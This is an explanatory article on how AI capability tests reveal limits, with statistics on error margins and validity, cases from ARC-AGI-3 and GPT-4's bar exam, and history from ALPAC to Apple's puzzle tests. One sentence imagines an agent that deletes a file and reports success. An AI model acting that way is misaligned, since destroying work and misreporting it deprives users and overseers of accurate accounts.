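# Testing AI models for their limits and reporting those limits honestly

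## What a limit of an AI model is and how tests show it

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do, how often they succeed and what harm they may cause. Most current work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and agents, which companies build by letting these models use tools and act over many steps. Developers train a model on very large amounts of text and then have to discover its abilities by experiment, because nobody specifies them in advance.

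Researchers usually test a model's limits with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The results reach people who never see the test, such as a hospital choosing software or an agency choosing which research to fund, and a report can mislead them by overclaiming or underclaiming. Overclaiming means stating that a system can do more, or does it more reliably, than the evidence shows, which can lead people to use a weak tool where its errors hurt someone. Underclaiming means stating that a system, or AI in general, can do less than the evidence shows. People may then be unprepared for what a model already does, or fund research on a problem that no longer exists.

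### Absent, unreliable and setup-dependent abilities

The claim that a model cannot do a task can mean three things. The model may lack the ability, in which case it fails every attempt in every setup tried. It may be unreliable, so that it sometimes succeeds but the user cannot predict when. Or its success may depend on the setup, so that it fails a bare test but succeeds with more attempts or a better harness (the software that gives the model tools, memory, time and output space).

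A harness can change a model's score substantially, as results on ARC-AGI-3 showed in 2026. This benchmark consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's investigation into a score of 13.3% for its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older history, the same model scored 38.3%.

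OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score. But ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has since tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives best scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that keeps the model's reasoning. At low reasoning effort the gap was wider, 17.5% against 98.0%. Anyone who saw only the 17.5% would have concluded that GPT-6 Astra was poor at unfamiliar games. ARC Prize now publishes both results because a shared minimal harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the provider's own harness is closer to what a customer gets.

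Allowing a model more attempts can raise its score a lot. A model that succeeds once in ten tries has an 88% chance of at least one success in twenty independent tries. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill and later, allowing several attempts, about 0.72, according to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. The higher figure is the right one if somebody can pick out the good attempt. A programmer can do that easily with a set of automatic tests, but someone asking for legal advice usually can't.

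Two agents can have the same average score but differ in reliability. Suppose both score 80% on 100 tasks. A steady agent solves the same 80 tasks every time and always fails the other 20, while an erratic agent solves any of the 100 four times out of five. People can learn which tasks not to give the steady agent, but they have to check everything the erratic one does. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference by running each task several times, taking its success rate p, computing (2p − 1)² and averaging over the tasks. The steady agent gets 1 and the erratic one 0.36. The measure deliberately leaves out ability, so steady failure also counts as consistent. They also check whether an agent copes with a reworded request or a broken tool, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much damage it does when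 it breaks a rule. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, reliability improved only a little over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose noticeably faster. The study predates the models of autumn 2026, which may have changed this trend.

### Ways of looking for limits

Testers have several methods, and each is blind to something.

- A fixed benchmark puts the same questions to every model and compares the scores. It stops showing limits once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, a state known as saturation.
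- Tasks of rising difficulty, such as longer programs or puzzles with more pieces, show where success begins to fall off.
- Altered versions of solved tasks change a detail that should not matter, such as the names or the wording. If the score drops, the model probably relied on a memorised answer or a brittle method.
- In a deliberate search for failures, testers hunt for inputs that break the model. They learn that a failure exists, though not how common it is in ordinary use.
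- A field trial puts the system in front of real users at their real work. It is slow and expensive, and it catches the mistakes people make with the system as well as the system's own.

A success in these tests is stronger evidence about what a model can do than a failure is. If a model writes a program that works, then it can write that program, in that harness and with those settings. Later failures only affect the estimate of how reliably it can do so. The exceptions are cases where the success wasn't real: a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question, a scorer that accepts wrong answers, or contamination, which means that test questions or answers were in the training data. Contamination spoiled the coding test SWE-bench Verified.

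A single failure has many possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or it may have misread a vague instruction, run out of space for its answer, lost its notes (as on ARC-AGI-3) or been graded against a faulty answer key. The 2025 dispute over Apple's puzzle tests was largely about which of these had happened. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds.

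Failed tests don't seem to prove that a model can't do a task, but they are evidence of it if the testers worked hard at elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, settings and repeated attempts to get the model's best performance. If ten teams have tried to get a model to do a task, with different tools and generous budgets, and all have failed, the task is probably beyond it for now. A single failed attempt by one team with one prompt is almost no evidence. A report of a failure therefore has to describe the effort behind it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without that description, a claim about a model is really a claim about one test configuration.

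### Margins, clean sheets and long tasks

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 80%. Another 200 questions of the same sort would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, which makes this variation easy to calculate. For a score s on n right-or-wrong questions, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), here √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 2.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, about 5.5 points either way. The model's score on the whole pool could plausibly be from 74.5% to 85.5%, and halving the margin would take 800 questions.

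The simple formula for the standard error is optimistic because it assumes that the questions are unrelated. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions, but they concern only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several answers wrong. When Miller corrected for this using real model results, the standard error was about three times as large as the simple formula gives.

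Comparisons between models need the same care. Miller gives an example in which two invented models differ by 3.1 points on the 164 problems of HumanEval, a programming test. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 7.2 points in favour of the higher-scoring model to 1.0 point in favour of the other, so the higher-scoring model may not be better. Models also choose their words partly at random, so one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such calculations, gives this as a reason to report error bars routinely.

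The formula does not work when a test finds no failures, because it then gives a margin of zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the "rule of three". A model that never fails in 300 runs could therefore still have a failure rate near 1%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that observing zero events does not show that the risk is zero, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts.

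*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight sets of prompts that testers use to check whether models give harmful answers. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 prompts, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many. Ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000, but the largest set has only 2,100. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts would have a 73% chance of giving none on one well-known set of 313. In a service that handles a million requests a day, a harm rate of 0.1% would mean a thousand harmful answers daily.

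The same reasoning helps avoid understating what a model can do. A model that fails all ten trials of a task could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, so it takes many more trials to support a claim that the model never succeeds.

Even when a model rarely fails at a single step, its chance of failing the whole task also grows with the number of steps. If a task needs 100 steps in a row and each step works 99% of the time, the whole task works 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. A model can therefore look nearly perfect on short questions and still fail most long tasks. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, so an agent that checks its work and fixes mistakes can do much better. The calculation gives a reason to test long tasks directly, but it is a poor predictor of how any particular agent will do on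 them.

### Whether the test measures the ability

A score with a tiny margin of error can still come from questions that test the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

The largest check of AI benchmarks on this point is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the Oxford Internet Institute. It began with 46,114 articles from 2018 to 2024, drawn from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, they recorded what the benchmark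 was supposed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers claimed.

About 78% of the articles defined the ability they meant to test, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 16.0% compared results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, such as the calculations above. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

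These weaknesses can make a score too high or too low. Some benchmarks reuse problems from school competitions that forbid calculators, where the problem setters choose numbers that are easy to work with. A high score on them would not predict how a model handles awkward numbers. Conversely, about a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, and a model that reasons correctly but gets the format wrong is recorded as unable to reason. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring skills such as formatting separately and studying errors to see whether they reflect a lack of the ability being tested.

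The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers scored only 0.524 for agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, and it stops at 2024, before much of the current testing of agents. It is good evidence of academic practice in those years, but weaker evidence of what a leading developer does now.

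A flawed benchmark may still support a modest claim. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start from the claim and ask what evidence it needs. They distinguish a criterion, which a tester can measure directly (accuracy on the questions in a certain algebra textbook), from a construct, which can't be measured directly (mathematical reasoning). Suppose a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Someone might infer that it can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, or that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The first inference stays close to the evidence, but the second goes well beyond it, because human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, for which Olympiad scores provide little evidence.

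The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the stronger the evidence for it has to be. Salaudeen and colleagues divide the question of evidence into five, which are roughly these for the Olympiad example. Do the problems cover the range of things that reasoning includes? Do the scores agree with other accepted measures of reasoning? Do they reflect only reasoning? Do they hold up in other settings and formats? And what could happen if people use the test this way, such as developers neglecting every skill it leaves out?

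Words like "reasoning" make it easy to overlook how far a conclusion goes beyond a test result. In humans, reasoning comes with broad knowledge and a working memory, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) warns that people carry those associations over to models. Concluding that a model cannot reason because it failed certain puzzles goes as far beyond the evidence as concluding that it can because it solved certain problems.

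### Results item by item, and GPT-4's bar exam

Readers need more than a single score to judge such inferences. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, published in *Science* in April 2023, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues asked researchers to break scores down by the task features that affect performance, design benchmarks that vary those features systematically, and publish the result for every test item along with information about the item. They cited an analysis in which only 4% of papers at top AI venues reported their evaluation results in full.

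One system classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. Breaking the results down by skin tone and gender showed that it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The average was correct, but a darker-skinned woman could not use it to judge how likely the system was to misclassify her.

In March 2023, the month before the proposal appeared, OpenAI launched GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for admission to legal practice in the United States, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Burnell told VentureBeat that this score was not enough to decide whether to trust the model with legal work, because nobody outside OpenAI could see which questions it had got wrong.

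In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) questioned GPT-4's reported percentile. He found no documented source for it in OpenAI's report, and the body that writes the exam publishes no official percentiles. A chart for the February sitting in Illinois does give a figure near the 90th percentile, but most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score well below candidates in general. Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score of 298 out of 400 and compared it with the scores of different candidates.

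| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile for the whole exam among those who passed. The body gives the 45th, which fits the paper's conversion chart, where a score of 300 is at the 48th percentile. The figures for the last two groups are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first ran the exam reject the re-estimate.

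The bottom right-hand figure in the table matters most to a law firm, because lawyers' work is closer to writing essays than to answering multiple-choice questions. It is also the least reliable figure. The original graders compared GPT-4's essays with sample good answers whose scores nobody knew, had no official marking guide and did not at first mark blind. Martínez replicated the multiple-choice result, getting 75.6% correct against 75.7% originally. When he varied the prompt, GPT-4 got 70.9% with a bare request to answer the question (64th percentile of first-time candidates) and 79.5% with worked examples and fuller instructions (87th percentile). OpenAI's headline figure was too high because of its comparison group, while the standard prompt slightly understated what GPT-4 could do on the multiple-choice half.

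GPT-4 is long out of date, so none of these percentiles describes a current model, but the case for publishing results item by item still applies. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* repeats the demand and supports it with a public archive of 10 million model responses to 155,000 test items.

The proposal has drawbacks. Labelling every item takes work, and some data are private. Breaking the results down by topic also widens the margin of error. If the 200 questions from earlier are divided evenly into ten topics, a score of 80% on any one topic has a margin of about 17 points. Publishing the questions also makes them available to whoever trains the next model, which conflicts with the advice of Bean and colleagues to keep some items secret. A tester can satisfy both the proposal and this advice by publishing most items in full and only the scores for the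 rest.

### What users and funders need from a report

Users need to know whether a result applies to the job they have in mind. That depends on the scope of the claim, meaning the model version, harness, settings, tasks and date it covers. A company that runs GPT-6 Astra in software that discards its reasoning should expect something nearer the lower ARC-AGI-3 score. Users also need the failure rate on work like their own, the number of trials behind it, and an upper bound on that rate where the testers saw no failures. They need to know how the model fails as well, because an accuracy figure counts an agent that stops and admits it is stuck the same as one that deletes a file and reports success, which can do far more harm. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government department ISED, asks evaluators to supply enough information for readers to understand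 a result, trust it and use it responsibly.

Funders are usually deciding about the future, so the kind of limit matters more to them than the exact failure rate. A grant to overcome a weakness is wasted if changing two settings removes it. An applicant who reports that models cannot do something should describe the prompts, tools and number of attempts, and say whether the newest models fail too. For claims of success, Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) offers policymakers three questions that funders can also use: what exactly the claim is, what the developer actually tested, and whether the two match. Burnell and colleagues suggested that funding agencies make releasing item-by-item results a condition of the grant, so that sceptical readers could check the failures themselves rather than trust the average.

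## Promises to research funders in machine translation and speech recognition, 1954 to the 1980s

US government agencies were already relying on reports of what computers could do with language in the 1950s, when they began paying for research on machine translation. They wanted to follow Soviet science, and few American scientists read Russian. The best-known evidence that a computer could help was a public demonstration in New York.

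### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer translating Russian sentences into English, run by an operator who knew no Russian. It translated more than sixty sentences, according to the press release. Most were short statements about chemistry, such as "Processing improves the quality of crude oil", and about a dozen covered politics, law and other general subjects.

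Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reconstructs how the system worked. Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown's language institute, and the linguist Paul Garvin chose the sentences first, then wrote a dictionary of only the 250 entries those sentences needed, counting word stems and endings separately. Each entry had at most two English equivalents and carried number codes that determined which of six rules the program applied. A rule typically checked a neighbouring word or ending for another code, then picked one of the equivalents or swapped the order of two words. For instance, the Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle", and the program used the ending to choose between them.

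Some of the codes worked only for the chosen sentences. In "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry", the program had to choose between the verbs "appears" and "constitutes". It picked "constitutes" because Garvin had put the right code on "compounds", although the verb's subject is "science". None of the sentences was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. Hutchins concludes that the system could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same patterns with a bigger dictionary, but that its designers had tailored the codes for the general sentences to the occasion.

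Dostert was open about some of this. He called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights, and said nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" computers might be translating texts in important subject areas in several languages, and that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Most newspapers reported both the tiny vocabulary and the forecast.

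One of Dostert's aims was to attract research money, and he succeeded. The CIA, working through the National Science Foundation, gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and nearly $1.5 million after that. The new team studied the 1954 coding for a few months, then abandoned it. The demonstration had shown that a computer could translate sentences its programmers had already seen, which was poor evidence for a forecast about new sentences.

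### How ALPAC measured quality and cost

Ten years later, the agencies wanted to know what their funding was producing, so they asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The government had no reliable way to measure translation quality, so one member, the psychologist John Carroll, devised one. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) describes it.

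Carroll took six English translations, three by people and three by computers, of a Russian book about machines and thought. He picked 144 sentences at random from four passages. His 36 raters were 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian and 18 English speakers who could read scientific Russian. Each rater saw only one translation of each sentence and did not know the translation's source.

The raters first scored each sentence for intelligibility, from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (perfectly clear). Fidelity to the original was harder to judge, especially for people who couldn't read Russian, so Carroll measured it indirectly. After studying the translation, the students read a careful English version of the original sentence, while the Russian readers read the original. They then scored how much they had learned from this second reading that they had not learned from the translation. A high score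 meant that the translation had lost or distorted much of the original.

The students gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. On Carroll's scale, 5 means that a reader grasps the general idea only after considerable study. The fidelity scores and reading times ranked the translations in almost the same order. Some machine sentences scored higher than some human ones, so a few chosen examples could have supported either side. This test was much better than the 1954 demonstration because it used random sentences, blind raters and human translations for comparison. Its main weakness was that the raters read sentences out of order, without the context that normally helps a reader understand a bad translation.

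ALPAC then asked whether cheap, unedited machine output would save money once readers' time was included. Per 1,000 Russian words, the machine cost $7.63. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that used part-time specialists, charged $21.60. The machine therefore saved $13.97, but each reader needed an extra 0.08 hours at $10 an hour, which cost 80 cents. For N readers the saving was

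S = 13.97 − 0.80N

and it disappeared at the eighteenth reader. One agency routinely distributed 175 copies of a translation, which would have turned the saving into a loss of about $126.

The break-even point depends heavily on the reading time. Carroll's raters took about twice as long to read machine output, and the committee used that figure. Another study the committee cited found readers only 21% slower, which would move the break-even point to more than 60 readers, although the readers in that study also understood less. The calculation for 175 copies assumes that somebody read every copy, but elsewhere the committee worried about translations that nobody read.

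The committee estimated the yearly cost for an agency that needed 11 million Russian words translated.

| Method | Quality | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | Good | $440,000 |
| Machine output corrected by editors | Fair | $400,000 |
| Outside contractors | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
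| Unedited machine output | Unsatisfactory | $80,000 or more |

The committee offered these estimates "with diffidence". It had no actual costs for the glossary systems, which it rated best, so it worked from the time savings their operators reported. Its case against corrected machine output was stronger. The Air Force's system cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words before overheads and took 109 days on average, while the Joint Publications Research Service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. There was also no shortage of translators, as the service had about 4,000 under contract and used some 300 in a typical month.

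### What happened to translation funding

The committee defined machine translation as useful output without human editing, and concluded that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text" and that none was in immediate prospect. It illustrated this with recent translations by four systems, one of which had translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". It then printed eleven sentences from the 1954 system, which read far better.

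Hutchins, in *ALPAC* (1996), calls this comparison a major flaw, because general systems working on unprepared text were bound to look worse than a demonstration system built for the sentences it translated. He is right that the comparison does not show a decline. But the ALPAC report did call the early sentences "simple or selected" and their quality "deceptively encouraging", which fairly describes how the demonstration had misled people.

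The committee wanted agencies to support computational linguistics as a science, and Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for it. Yet Hutchins says the report ended substantial US funding of machine translation for some twenty years and convinced other scientists that the whole idea was hopeless. That conclusion went well beyond the evidence, because the committee had studied the needs of US government readers, mostly for Russian science, and had not looked at what businesses or speakers of other languages might want.

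Its widely repeated figure of $20 million for past spending includes conferences, research abroad and, probably, a good deal of computer equipment. Hutchins puts American spending on machine translation research itself closer to $12–13 million.

### The Lighthill report

A few years later, British funders faced a similar decision about AI as a whole. The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more applications for AI grants, and researchers in Edinburgh were pressing for an expensive American computer. The council's head, Brian Flowers, asked for an outside opinion from Sir James Lighthill, a famous hydrodynamicist (McCarthy, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*). Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey with comments by other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues,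 1973).

Lighthill saw respectable but often disappointing progress in automating particular tasks, such as reading printed characters, and in using computers to model the brain and nervous system. He was much harsher about the research meant to connect the two, which he identified mainly with building robots. He found its results even more disappointing and the reasons for doing it unclear. He argued that without that connection, AI was not really one field.

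Lighthill's general explanation for the disappointments was the combinatorial explosion. If a program solves a problem by trying sequences of actions, and has ten possible actions at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps and ten billion of ten. A program that succeeds with a few toy blocks on a table may therefore be useless in a factory, and a computer ten times as fast lets it search only one step further. Lighthill thought that programs avoided the explosion only when people built in a lot of knowledge about a particular subject, so their success was not evidence of general intelligence. Pierce had drawn a similar lesson from translation, finding that work with miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive".

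Donald Michie, who led the machine intelligence group in Edinburgh, defended robots as a way to study how a machine could combine seeing, planning and acting. His group's robot Freddy could pick parts out of a heap and assemble a toy car. John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", objected that Lighthill's categories left out the field's central subject, which was problem solving in general, whether or not it had an immediate use or resembled what brains do. He also pointed out that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start. Much of their work was on ways to search less. For example, a rule of thumb that cuts the options at each step from ten to three reduces the number of possible six-step sequences from a million to 729.

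This reply answers the claim that the explosion makes general AI impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone had found good enough rules of thumb outside small problems. McCarthy himself complained that too many AI papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining the mechanism.

The online archive's introduction to the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and at the research council that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but the next major national effort began only after a review meeting in September 1982. It became part of the Alvey Programme for computing research.

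### Harpy and the speech targets

In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had meanwhile tried to avoid vague promises by setting numerical targets before the work began. Its speech understanding programme ran from 1971 to 1976 and cost about $15 million. DARPA wanted a system that could understand connected speech from several speakers, using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, with semantic errors below 10%. A semantic error meant misunderstanding the request, so mishearing an unimportant word did not count. The system could use no more than about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech.

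The targets were ambitious because hardly anyone had experience with connected speech. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met them. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, worked for men and women, had a semantic error rate of 5%, and used roughly a tenth of the allowed computing.

Harpy managed this partly because its grammar limited what users could say. Its designers combined every sentence the grammar permitted into one large network of sounds. The program searched for the path through the network that best matched the recording, dropping unpromising paths as it went. Users requested documents from a collection, and the grammar allowed an average of only about 33 words at any point in a sentence. A user who rephrased a request in a way the grammar did not allow could not expect Harpy to recognize it, even if every word was in the vocabulary.

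DARPA's targets had specified the size of the vocabulary but not the grammar. A competing system from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman allowed nearly 200 words at each point in a sentence and understood only 44% of its test sentences. It may have been a worse recogniser or had a harder task, and nobody could tell which from the results.

DARPA did not fund the five-year follow-on programme that researchers had hoped for. Accounts of the reasons differ. The programme had always had a fixed term, and Harpy was still far too slow for live conversation on the computers of 1976. Sceptics doubted that meeting the target with such a restricted grammar was progress towards ordinary speech. George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975, wanted research with clearer military uses.

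### The shared evaluations of the 1980s

Pierce, the chairman of ALPAC, had also attacked speech recognition, writing in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal that the field attracted money through glamour and deceit. When DARPA returned to speech research in the 1980s, it worked with the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and adopted a procedure that made it much harder to attract money in either way.

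Every team got the same recordings to develop its system. In one widely used collection, people read out questions about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The organisers held back other recordings for the test, so nobody could tailor a system to them as Dostert and Garvin had tailored theirs. The teams ran their systems on the test recordings, and the bureau's software scored all the transcripts in the same way, usually by word error rate:

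word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

A transcript of a 100-word passage with three wrong words, one missing and one extra has an error rate of 5%.

The evaluations also dealt with the problem that had made Harpy's result hard to interpret. Researchers reported a grammar's perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a system has to choose between at each point, so a funder could see how much of a score came from restricting what people said. Sphinx, a Carnegie Mellon system of the late 1980s, got 96% of words right with a grammar of perplexity 20 and 94% at perplexity 60. With no grammar, so that any of 997 words could come next, it got 71%.

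Demonstrations had shown funders successes that the researchers had selected. Shared tests also counted the failures, and funders could use them to compare teams on the same task and to see whether systems had improved since the previous year. But a good score didn't mean a system would be useful. Prepared sentences read into a good microphone are easier for a system to recognize than ordinary conversation, and a team can improve its score on naval questions without its system getting any better at conversation.

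### Whether overclaiming caused the cuts

People often describe this history in terms of "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapse because researchers promised too much, and machine translation partly fits that description. Hutchins faults the US agencies for accepting optimistic predictions far too uncritically, and disappointment with the results led the agencies to commission an inquiry.

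But several projects had ended before ALPAC reported. The universities of Washington and Michigan stopped work in 1962 and Harvard in 1964, and Georgetown received no funding after 1963. Projects continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, found only a small number of American institutions still in the field. The report probably hastened a decline that was already under way. The committee's economic argument also had little to do with broken promises. Heavy spending on a small industry with more translators than work would have been hard to justify even if the forecasts had been modest and accurate.

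The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 column in *Communications of the ACM*, that AI had no general freeze in the 1970s and grew steadily through the decade. According to his slides, membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership figures measure interest rather than grant money, and some laboratories did lose funding. According to a summary of his interview with the podcast network TWiT, the idea of a general freeze came from insiders at a few privileged laboratories that lost easy government money. In a later *Communications of the ACM* column, he says the real winter came after the 1980s, when a government-funded boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, collapsed.

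Politics also affected funding. From 1969, a US law known as the Mansfield Amendment required defence-funded research to have a direct military purpose, which hurt open-ended AI work no matter how honestly researchers described it. The historian Jon Agar found that the British research council had steered Lighthill's supposedly independent inquiry, and that Lighthill believed throughout his career in tying research closely to practical problems.

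The critics have faced the opposite charge, that they underestimated future progress. According to Hutchins, one of the four systems whose output the committee printed in 1966 was probably a forerunner of Systran, which the US Air Force adopted in 1970 and the European Commission began using later that decade. Rough translations were evidently more useful to some readers than the committee had allowed. But its short-term forecast about the quality of unedited translation was right, and the underclaiming came mostly from readers who took "no immediate prospect" to mean "never". The committee had called rapid success "very unlikely" without ruling it out, and had quoted a researcher, Victor Yngve, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible.

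Lighthill is more open to the charge, because he used the failures of the time to question whether general AI research was worth supporting. Today's language models translate, write programs and hold conversations without separate hand-written rules for each task, the kind of generality he doubted. His preference for practical goals has held up better, since the transformer, the design behind most of these models, came out of work on machine translation at Google in 2017.

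## Apple's puzzle tests and when a failure shows inability

Lighthill had argued that programs able to handle a few toy blocks would break down as problems grew. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and four colleagues at Apple tested whether the same was true of reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time without changing the rules.

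- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, with a third peg to help. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces at opposite ends of a row swap places by sliding into the empty space or jumping over one piece of the other colour.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
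- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, without tools such as a programming language. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move failed the whole attempt. To see what reasoning added, Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini.

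On the easiest puzzles, the models that answered directly did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On puzzles of medium difficulty the reasoning models pulled ahead. On the hardest ones, every model fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi this collapse began at seven or eight disks. The amount of reasoning also changed in an odd way. It grew as the puzzles got harder, then shrank near the point of collapse, although the models mostly had plenty of their allowance of 64,000 tokens left. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.)

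Two other results suggested that solution length alone did not explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. When the prompt included a complete algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

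*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a column in Communications of the ACM, went further and concluded from the result that models like Claude and o3 had only a remote chance of reaching artificial general intelligence, though it admitted that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

### The Tower of Hanoi and the output limit

The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, assumed 10 tokens a move. At that rate, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks take about 82,000 tokens. The models could write only 64,000, so none could have passed, however well it understood the puzzle.

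The table gives the length of the answer for different numbers of disks. The last two columns give the chance of finishing without a mistake for a model that gets each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | No mistakes at 99% | No mistakes at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
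| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | almost 0 | 0.03% |

The output limit explains the failures at 13 disks and above, but it can't explain the collapse at eight, where the answer needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen initially put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that models rewrote the whole list after every move. Commenters pointed out that they don't, and in a corrected version Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen then argued that models stop early to avoid a very long answer, and quoted one model's output that stated this reason.

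In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and answered that the mistakes come early. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. This is a good reply, because if a model had only stopped to save space, its list of moves would be correct up to the point where it stopped.

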